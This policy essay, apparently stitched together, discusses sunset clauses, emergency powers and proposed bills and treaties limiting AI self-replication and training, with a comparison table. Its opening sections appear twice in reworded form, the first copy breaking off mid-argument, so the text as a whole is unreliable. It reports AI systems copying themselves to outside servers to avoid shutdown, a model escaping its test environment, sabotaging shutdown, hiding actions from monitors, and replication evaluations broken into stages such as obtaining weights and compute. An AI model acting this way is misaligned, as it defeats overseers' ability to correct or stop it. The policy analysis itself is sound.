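# Sunset Clauses, Emergency Powers and Temporary Limits on AI Replication

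## Why AI copying might be limited, and what a temporary limit is

A copying limit restricts how many copies of an AI system anyone may make or run, or who may start them. Some advocates want these limits to last only until developers can show that the systems are safe to copy. Governments have similarly promised that restrictions imposed during wars, epidemics and terrorist emergencies would be temporary, and scientists have promised the same when pausing a line of research. Whether a limit on AI copying would end depends partly on what it restricts, and "copying an AI" covers several different acts.

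### What it means to copy an AI

A modern AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers (often many billions) set during training. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips. The running process is called an instance. It takes in text or other input, produces output, and keeps a working memory of its own task, called its context.

An AI model can be copied by duplicating its file, which costs little more than storage, or by starting another instance from an existing file, which uses chips for as long as the instance runs. A cap on one kind of copying does little to limit the other. A company under a strict cap on files could still run a million instances from a single file, and a cap on instances in licensed data centres would not stop someone from stealing the file and running it elsewhere.

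Copies also differ in how closely they match the original. An identical copy has the same weights and behaves differently from the original only as their contexts diverge. An altered copy has different weights, usually because someone has trained it further. This matters for any limit meant to end once safety is proven, because a test of the original is good evidence about an identical copy in similar conditions but much weaker evidence about an altered one.

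A human may order a new copy of an AI system, as a company does whenever it adds capacity to meet demand. In self-replication, an AI system starts further running copies of itself without a human ordering it. The distinction is blurry in practice. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to do the job. The user asked for a faster connection and never thought about the copies. The example is plausible, since they cite the maker of one model, Kimi K2.5, which advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. A literal ban on self-replication would make this an offence, while a rule that treated consent to the task as consent to the copies would permit nearly all self-replication.

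*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent, meaning an AI that acts through software tools, maintains a service on a cluster of machines. Its instructions don't mention replication, and the experimenters watch whether heavy load or scarce resources lead it to copy itself anyway, which an engineer might consider a good way to keep the service running.

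What a limit should count also depends on which object one takes the AI to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues for each of several ideas of what "I" refers to. One version learned to describe itself as its weight file, which ends only when no copy of the file exists anywhere. Another learned to describe itself as one running process, which ends when the process stops, even if a new process picks up the same context. Shutting down one of a thousand instances does the AI no harm on the first idea, but on the second it ends someone, if an AI is someone at all. When asked whether an identical deployment was itself, the weights version said yes in 70% of responses, the process version in none, and the untrained models in fewer than 1%. Because a modest amount of training can change the AI's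 answer, a legislature would have to choose the unit itself.

### The safety case

The worry about copying is about misaligned AI systems, whose goals and conduct do not reliably match what their overseers intend. An operator can switch off a misaligned system running on one machine. Once the system has spread to machines outside the operator's control, no single switch turns off every copy, and each copy can start more.

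Copies of the same weights probably share the same faults, and they may share the same motives. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggest that copying an AI whose goals do not refer to itself produces a population of agents with the same motives. They add that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would strain a legal system that relies on individuals fearing punishment. Hao and Ho's results are weak evidence for the same concern. Their weights versions approved their own shutdown in 74% of responses when an identical deployment would take over the work, and in 18% when the substitute was unrelated. These were choices in written scenarios, and no model shut down or copied anything.

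In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which included progress in models' ability to self-replicate. The report draws on RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the component skills: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and keeping access to it. UK AISI describes one task in which an agent must deploy working copies of itself across a network, and the copy is then tested on whether it can do the same. Each copy consists of a served set of weights and the script that drives the agent. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

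UK AISI nonetheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of real actions. Models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A real attempt would also have to complete every stage without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, for example, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, though a system that could retry would do better. The institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

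Newer tests have weakened the first of these caveats. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published experiments on internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters (small by current standards) could perform the separate steps of replication but struggled to finish the whole sequence. A model called GLM-5.2 and stronger ones finished it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic expects small models to finish the sequence autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This is one company's extrapolation, and Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that the experiments do not establish that autonomous replication is happening in the real world.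 But if the forecast is even roughly right, inspectors who enforced a limit only at data centres would miss some of the copies that most worry people.

### The claim on the other side

A ban on copying needs more justification if some AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for the systems' own sake. People do not ordinarily need the state's permission to have children. If an AI had moral status comparable to a person's, forbidding it to copy itself would restrict something like reproductive freedom, and whoever imposed the rule would have to justify it as they would a similar restriction on people. Bostrom and Shulman supply a premise for this argument when they suggest that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence.

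However, they think freedom of reproduction needs adapting for AIs with superhuman reproductive capabilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the political speech of billionaires. Equal status does not require the same rules for everyone, and the ease of copying digital minds may justify different ones. Some of their reasons for limits, such as the effect of mass-produced minds on elections, would outlast any safety emergency.

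The argument also assumes that reproductive freedom protects copying, but a copy is not much like a child. It is complete from the start, has its original's dispositions, and takes only some computing to make. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) lists, among the difficult decisions ahead, the question of what it would mean morally to copy such an AI and run two or more copies.

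It is hard to tell whether any present system has an interest in being copied. Hao and Ho asked models to approve or refuse a complete copy of a deployment when copying would not improve performance. Models approved a copy of themselves in 15% of responses and never approved a copy of an unrelated deployment. In versions trained to identify with their weights, those rates were 53% and 29%. Much of the increase was therefore a general readiness to approve copying, and the preference for their own copy grew only from 15 to 24 percentage points. A preference that training changes this easily seems like weak grounds for a right, though human preferences also owe a lot to upbringing and we do not discount them for it.

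A limit on copying might also benefit the AIs. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, because the market would reward compliance.

The closest they come to endorsing a temporary limit is a proposition about a "critical period". They reason that misaligned AIs might threaten civilisation until law enforcement can adequately defend against them, and that until then society may need extra protective measures, such as regulating the creation of such AIs. The proposition is about creation, but it covers copying fairly naturally, because starting another instance of a misaligned AI creates another misaligned AI. The period ends when law enforcement can defend against misaligned AIs, not when AIs are aligned. That could happen while many AIs are still misaligned. Equally, developers might verify the alignment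 of one model while the police were still unable to defend against others.

Bostrom and Shulman also think society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for the restrictions it puts on them. They think the case is strongest where society can compensate them after the need for intense safety measures has passed, and they suggest preserving the saved states of early AIs so that it can. A copying limit that counted stored files as copies would forbid preserving them, which is another reason to distinguish stored files from running instances.

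### The parts of a temporary limit

A temporary limit includes terms for ending it. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay about whether to prevent the creation of AIs with moral status, distinguishes absolute prevention from prevention that lasts only while certain conditions hold. It argues for the second kind because the reasons for prevention, such as ignorance of what these minds would need, may fade. Not every proposal includes such terms. The draft treaty in *Article XV*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, is "of unlimited duration".

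Suppose an AI system spreads through a country's hospital computers, and parliament responds by capping the number of copies anyone may run. An emergency power is an authority that a state holds only while a declared danger lasts. Here, a minister could lower the cap overnight, but that power would end when the government declared the outbreak over. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature extends it, so the cap might lapse after two years without a fresh vote. A review clause requires an examination of the law by a set date but does not end it. The minister would have to report on the cap within two years, and the cap would stay in force whatever the report concluded.

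A lifting condition is a stated fact or finding that triggers the relaxing or ending of a limit, such as a certificate from a named laboratory that the AI's conduct matches its overseers' intentions. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* calls these exit conditions and suggests several, including lower risk, better tools for reading a system's internal states, agreement among experts, and new protective institutions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says it remains unclear which conditions should determine when such measures are relaxed.

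The ratchet effect is the tendency of state powers to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. In the hospital case, parliament drops the cap but keeps the register of copies and the inspectors it hired to enforce the cap.

In practice, these devices differ in what happens when nobody acts. A limit with a sunset clause expires, while a limit with a review clause, or with a condition for lifting it that nobody tests, stays in force.

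### How far the comparison with emergency powers goes

Emergency powers are a natural model for a temporary copying limit. Both address a danger that ordinary law cannot yet handle, and the critical period is roughly the time before it can. Both are also justified by urgency. If Anthropic's forecast is measured in months, a government that waits for proof may find the copies already out of reach. In both cases, governments ask people to accept a restriction partly on the promise that it will end.

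The comparison with emergency powers is weaker here because AIs, unlike citizens under a curfew, cannot vote out the government that restricts them. Bostrom and Shulman note that existing systems are generally unable to defend any interests they have and would depend on human advocates. There is some precedent for restricting people who cannot vote, since wartime governments have interned foreigners. Companies that earn money by running copies would also be powerful opponents of a copying limit, and their pressure may well help to end it. But they would be acting in their commercial interest, which differs from the AIs' interest wherever buyers want a large and obedient workforce.

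Uncertainty about the moral status of AI systems also makes it harder to weigh the benefits of a copying limit against its harms. A court reviewing a curfew knows that the people kept indoors have rights, even if it finds the danger greater. With a copying limit, the court would not know whether there was any harm beyond lost business and lost benefits to users, and it could easily treat the possible harm to AI systems as zero year after year.

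The most serious difference, I think it is fair to say, concerns the danger itself.

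## Why AI copying might be limited, and what a temporary limit is

A copying limit is a rule that restricts how many copies of an AI system anyone may make or run, or who may start them. Some people who argue for such rules want them to last only until developers can show that the systems are safe to copy. Governments have promised that measures would be temporary during wars, epidemics and terrorist emergencies, and scientists have promised the same when they paused a line of research. Whether a limit on AI copying would end depends partly on what it restricts, and "copying an AI" can mean several different acts.

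### What it means to copy an AI

A modern AI model is stored as a file containing its weights, the numbers (often many billions) set during training. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. The running process, called an instance, takes in text or other input, produces output, and keeps a working memory (its context) of its task.

An AI model can be copied by duplicating its file, which takes little more than storage, or by starting another instance from an existing file, which ties up chips for as long as it runs. A cap on one does little to limit the other. A company under a strict cap on files could still run a million instances from a single file, and a cap on instances in licensed data centres would not stop a thief from taking the file elsewhere.

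Copies also differ in how closely they match the original. An identical copy has the same weights and behaves differently only as its context diverges from the original's. An altered copy has different weights, usually because someone has trained it further. This matters for any limit meant to end once safety is proven, because a test of the original gives good evidence about an identical copy in similar conditions but much weaker evidence about an altered one.

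A human may order a copy of an AI system, as a company does whenever it adds capacity to meet demand. In self-replication, an AI system starts further running copies of itself without a human ordering it. The line between the two is blurry in practice. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to do the job. The user ordered the result but never thought about the copies. As evidence that this is plausible, the paper cites the maker of the Kimi K2.5 model, which advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. A literal ban on self-replication would make the assistant's copying an offence, while a rule that treated consent to the task as consent to the copies would permit nearly all such copying.

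*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent (an AI that acts through software tools) handles routine service work on a cluster of machines. No instruction mentions replication. The experimenters watch whether heavy load or scarce resources lead the agent to copy itself anyway, which an engineer might consider a reasonable way to keep the service running.

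What a limit should count also depends on what one takes the AI to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues for each of five ideas of what "I" refers to. One version learned to describe itself as its weight file, which ends only when every copy is gone. Another learned to describe itself as one running process, which ends when the process stops, even if a new process picks up the same context. Shutting down one of a thousand instances would end somebody on the process view, if there is anybody there, while on the weights view the AI would lose nothing. When Hao and Ho asked whether an identical deployment was "me", the weights version answered yes in 70% of responses, the process version in none, and the untrained models in fewer than 1%. A legislature would have to choose its own unit, because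 a modest amount of training can change the AI's answer.

### The safety case

The worry about copying concerns misaligned AI systems, whose goals and conduct do not reliably match what their overseers intend. An operator can switch off a misaligned system that runs on one machine. Once the system has spread to machines outside the operator's control, no single switch turns off every copy, and each copy can start more.

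Copies of the same weights probably share the same faults, and they may share the same motives. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute observe that copying an AI whose goals do not refer to itself in particular produces many agents with the same motives. They add that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would strain a legal system that relies on individuals' fear of punishment. Hao and Ho's results weakly support the concern about shared motives. Their weights versions approved their own shutdown in 74% of responses when an identical deployment would take over the work, but in only 18% when the replacement was unrelated. However, these were choices in written scenarios, and no model shut down or copied anything.

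The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress toward self-replication. It draws on RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of component skills such as obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and keeping access to it. UK AISI describes one task in which an agent must deploy working copies of itself across a network. Each copy consists of a served set of weights and the script that drives the agent, and the task also checks whether the copy can replicate in turn. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60% on these.

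UK AISI nonetheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. Models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A real attempt would also require completing all the stages without anyone noticing. As a rough illustration, a model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, or more often if it could retry. The institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

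Newer tests come closer to real conditions. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported experiments on internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters (small by current standards) could perform the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic expects small models to do so autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This is one company's extrapolation, and Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that the experiments do not show that autonomous replication is happening in the real world. But if the forecast is even roughly right,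 a limit enforced only at data centres would miss some of the copies that most worry people.

### The claim on the other side

A ban on copying could restrict something like reproductive freedom if some AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. People do not ordinarily need the state's permission to have children, and whoever stopped an AI with comparable standing from copying itself would owe it the sort of justification that people could demand. One premise for this argument comes from Bostrom and Shulman, who suggest that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence.

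However, they think freedom of reproduction needs adapting for AIs with superhuman reproductive capabilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the political speech of billionaires. Even if digital minds have equal status, the ease of copying them may justify different rules. Some of the reasons they give for limits, such as the effect of mass-produced minds on elections, would still apply after any safety emergency ended.

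The argument also depends on reproductive freedom covering copying, and a copy is not much like a child. It is complete from the start, has its original's dispositions, and takes only some computing to make. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks what it would mean morally to copy an AI with moral status and run two or more copies, but leaves the question open.

It is hard to tell whether any present system has an interest in being copied. Hao and Ho asked models whether to approve a complete copy of a deployment that would not improve performance. Models that had not been trained to identify with their weights approved a copy of themselves in 15% of responses and never approved a copy of an unrelated deployment. Models that had been trained to do so approved these copies in 53% and 29% of responses. Much of the increase therefore came from a general readiness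 to approve copying, and the models' preference for their own copy grew only from 15 to 24 percentage points. A preference that training changes this easily seems like weak ground for a right to be copied, though upbringing also shapes human preferences, and we don't usually discount them for that reason.

A limit on copying might even benefit the AIs. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, because buyers would pay for compliance.

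The closest they come to endorsing a temporary limit is a proposition about a "critical period". They reason that misaligned AIs might threaten civilisation until law enforcement can adequately defend against them, and that until then society may need extra protective measures, such as regulating the creation of such AIs. The proposition is about creation, but it covers copying fairly naturally, because starting another instance of a misaligned AI creates another misaligned AI. The period ends when the defenders have become good enough, which could happen while many AIs are still misaligned. Equally, developers might verify the alignment of one model while the police still couldn't defend against others.

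Bostrom and Shulman also think that society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restricting them, and that the case is especially strong where society can compensate them after the need for intense safety measures has passed. They suggest preserving the saved states of early AIs for that purpose. A copying limit that counted stored files as copies would forbid this, which is another reason to distinguish files from instances.

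### The parts of a temporary limit

A temporary limit includes terms for when it ends. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay about whether to prevent the creation of AIs with moral status, distinguishes absolute prevention from prevention that lasts only while certain conditions hold. It favours the provisional kind because the reasons for prevention, such as ignorance of what these minds would need, may fade. Some proposals have no such terms. Article XV of the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, makes the treaty "of unlimited duration".

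Suppose that an AI system spreads through a country's hospital computers and parliament responds by capping the number of copies anyone may run. An emergency power is an authority that a state holds only while a declared danger lasts. It might let a minister lower the cap overnight, but only until the government declares the outbreak over. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature extends it, so the cap might lapse after two years without a new vote. A review clause requires someone to examine the law by a set date but does not end it. The minister might have to report on the cap within two years, but the cap would stay in force whatever the report concluded.

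A lifting condition is a stated fact or finding that, once established, is meant to lead a state to relax or end a limit. One example is a certificate from a named laboratory that the AI's conduct matches its overseers' intentions. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* calls these exit conditions and suggests candidates including lower risk, better tools for reading a system's internal states, agreement among experts, and new protective institutions. Nobody has settled which to use. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it still unclear which conditions should decide when the parties to international agreements limiting AI development relax their measures.

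The ratchet effect is the tendency of state powers to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterward. In the hospital case, parliament drops the cap but keeps the register of copies and the inspectors it hired to enforce the cap.

In practice, these devices differ in what happens when nobody acts. A limit with a sunset clause expires, while one with a review clause, or with a lifting condition that nobody tests, stays in force.

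### How far the comparison with emergency powers goes

Emergency powers are a natural model for a temporary copying limit. Both respond to a danger that ordinary law cannot yet handle, and the critical period is roughly the time before it can. Both are also justified by urgency. If Anthropic is right that small models are months away from spreading unaided, a government that waits for proof may act only after the copies are beyond its control. People accept both partly because they are promised to be temporary.

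The comparison with emergency powers weakens because AIs, unlike citizens under a curfew, cannot vote out the government that restricts them. Bostrom and Shulman note that existing systems are generally unable to defend any interests they have and would depend on human advocates. This has some precedent, since wartime governments have interned foreigners who could not vote. Powerful companies that earn money by running copies would oppose a copying limit, and their pressure may well help to end it. But they would be acting on commercial interests, which conflict with the AIs' interests wherever buyers want a large and obedient workforce.

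Uncertainty about the moral status of AI systems also makes the weighing harder. A court reviewing a curfew knows that the people kept indoors have rights, even if it decides that the danger outweighs them. A court reviewing a copying limit would know that the limit could mean lost business and lost benefits to users, but not whether it also harmed the AI systems themselves. The court could easily treat that possible harm as zero, year after year.

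Wars and epidemics end, but a misaligned AI does not become safer with time. UK AISI notes that the cost of developing a system of a given capability has historically fallen quickly, and cites estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, so the ability to cause the original emergency spreads while the limit is in force. The danger passes only if people solve alignment or build defences, and Arbel and colleagues allow that nobody may ever solve alignment. Lawmakers put an expiry date in an ordinary emergency law because they can reasonably guess that the emergency will be over by then. For a copying limit, that guess could be badly wrong, and the law could lapse just as replication gets easier. But a limit without an expiry date could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

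## How current proposals say that limits on AI would end

Few current proposals directly limit the copying of AI systems. Most would stop companies from training or developing powerful systems, usually until some event, such as new rules or a scientific consensus, that nobody has to bring about by a set date. A limit on training can continue or end without changing how many copies of an existing model anyone may run, so the two kinds of limit need separate treatment.

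### Limits on copying

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the gravest risks from AI. They agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

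The scientists set no end to the Beijing rule, though an end matters less for this rule than for a cap on copies, which would also restrict companies. Under the Beijing rule, a company could start a million copies as long as a person ordered them. An AI system, however, would need permission for every copy even if developers verified that it was aligned, and the scientists named no body that could grant a general release.

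The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a moratorium on developing future systems that could escape human control, including those that can self-replicate, in its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025). "Moratorium" suggests a pause, but the headline recommendation does not specify what event would end it. Verified alignment would be an odd condition for ending it, because an aligned model can be just as able to replicate as a misaligned one. UK AISI's tests also show that the ability to replicate comes in degrees, so a regulator would have to choose the score at which a model counts as capable.

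The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the nearest thing to an emergency power over running copies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July, and it was still in committee at the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page for the bill. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

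The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a model hiding its actions from monitors. They also include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, an early step in self-replication. An order to stop running a model would in effect limit it to zero running copies. The company would have to preserve the weights, so somebody could start the model again.

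The bill sets no terms for lifting an order, and orders do not expire. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The Secretary must report the incident and the order to Congress, but Congress need not vote on the order. The audits that follow an order check whether the company has obeyed it, not whether the model has become safe.

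If a developer needs four months to find the fault and retrain the model, both of its routes for challenging the order will have closed by the time it has its best evidence. The Secretary could presumably still withdraw the order, and a court that received a petition in time could consider whether the shutdown was proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, as the bill requires. The Secretary would have to update the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but nobody would have a duty to review the order again.

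In support of the bill, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It adds that the Department of Commerce recently had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a supporter, points to controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Those tests are a good reason to want a kill switch, but it would work badly against a copy that had already escaped. The small models that Anthropic tested on household devices would probably also fall below the $100 million threshold.

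In the document that describes the character it intends for Claude, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. That could one day include letting Claude start copies of itself without asking. The aim has no date, and Anthropic would presumably judge how much trust had grown.

### Limits on training and development

The most developed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requiring approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. A council, initially made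 up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other states. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The proposed halt is based on the claim that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. This also makes the halt hard to end, because the council would have to recognise a solution that no existing institution is competent to check. The related draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It has unlimited duration and leaves the end to whatever the parties later decide.

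The agreement would hardly limit copying. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI, and inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If an existing model turned out to be misaligned, the training limits would not reduce the number of its copies. The limits would also tend to weaken without anyone lifting them. As algorithms improve, developers get more capable models from the same number of operations, so a threshold of 10^24 operations would allow stronger systems each year. This is partly why the agreement restricts research as well as training, and why the parties could change the threshold.

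Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could accept the rest of their reasoning and still want an expiry date.

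The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, has a clearer lifting condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. People could in principle measure both, but the signatories appointed nobody to do so. The choice of measure could settle the result. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If that share fell to 15%, people could still disagree about whether it amounted to a consensus.

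### The American bills

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, puts the first threshold somewhat higher, at exceeding human performance across most domains. The bill sets no condition for lifting the ban, so only a new law could end it.

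The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would cover the development of systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more, ten times the limit Scher and colleagues set. DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10^24 operations, would exceed their limit but not the one in this proposal. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

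Both conditions for ending the pause concern the department rather than the AI. The pause could therefore end with every model as misaligned as when it began, if the department had written clear but undemanding rules. It could also continue long after somebody had solved alignment, if the department was still hiring. "Fully staffed" is an especially awkward test because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Sanders and Casar's summary uses the looser phrase "up and running", and a court might have to decide what either phrase means.

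Under the bill, the pause would continue if President Trump, who opposes this kind of regulation, left the department unstaffed. Opponents of regulation would therefore have to build the regulator before they could end the pause, and the companies would probably press them to do it quickly. It is unclear whether this would produce good rules, since the same opponents would be choosing the staff.

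The end of the pause might also change little for the leading companies. The bill would permanently ban any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to automate AI research, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that current systems already qualify, because the bill's sponsors claim in their release that models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, a company's best models could still be banned after the pause ends. The bill would lift the ban on a system only if the company removed the trait under the department's supervision, but a company may not be able to remove a general ability to do research from a model without making it much less useful.

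Reason also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement (in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same), and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

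The sponsors answer that the companies have already accepted the principle of stopping if their technology outruns their safeguards. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they quote Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop, halt or pause in that case, and complain that none has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Casar tells those who would rather rely on voluntary commitments that no other industry works that way.

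He has a harder time answering people who object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would start without them. Scher and colleagues, who strongly support a halt, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. A new cabinet department would probably need longer than that to hire its staff and write its rules. The pause could easily outlast the American lead, and pressure to end it early would then grow regardless of progress in alignment research.

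The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. Legislators would then argue over whether a particular law did enough to meet that condition. Because most AI instances run in data centres, the moratorium would slow growth in the number that companies could run, but it would not cap that number.

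Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a narrower bill. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a CNBC report, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Requiring approval is better than ending a pause when an office opens, because an official would have to review and approve a specific activity. Khanna has not announced a deadline for the agency's decision.

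His ban would cover one kind of self-replication, in which a model trains a better successor and starts it running, making an altered copy of itself. It would not cover a model that only copied its weights onto another machine, unless the model tampered with its containment to do so.

One reason Khanna gives is the danger of losing control of such systems, and he told CNBC that there was "a civilizational extinction risk". The progressive news site Common Dreams reports the opposing view of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who wants guardrails to be voluntary and thinks Congress is less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. Johnson's objection also applies to ending a limit. If officials cannot tell which systems are dangerous, they cannot tell when the danger has passed, and their agency is likely to refuse every application or accept the companies' word.

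Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would limit only recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans. In an interview released on 11 November and linked by Reason, he described it as a limit "until we have better control on the situation". That wording doesn't define "better control", so no one could show that ending the limit next year, or never ending it, was a mistake.

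The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which Hamza Chaudhry published on 4 December 2026, would work more like the approval of medicines. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute's summary mentions no end to either rule. But a testing requirement can stay in force while testers approve safe systems one at a time. A copying limit could work the same way, and a tester could clear one model for copying while the rule still applied to the rest. Altered copies would need their own tests.

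### Who has to act

The table sets these terms side by side. Where a proposal contains both a ban and a pause, each has its own row.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Temporary? | What ends it | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | An AI's copying or improving itself without human approval | No | Nothing, though a human may approve each case | The person approving | Rule stays |
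| AI Kill Switch Act | Running one company's model after an incident | Not stated | Nothing stated | Secretary of Homeland Security, or a court on petition | Order stays |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and related research | Yes, perhaps for decades | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Not stated; a US–China council governs | Halt stays |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Conditional | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Prohibition stays |
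| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | No | A new law | Congress | Ban stays |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing systems of 10^25 operations or more | Yes | New department has its staff and rules | In effect, the department | Pause stays |
| Sanders's data centre bill | Building data centres | Yes | A law that safeguards the public | Congress | Moratorium stays |
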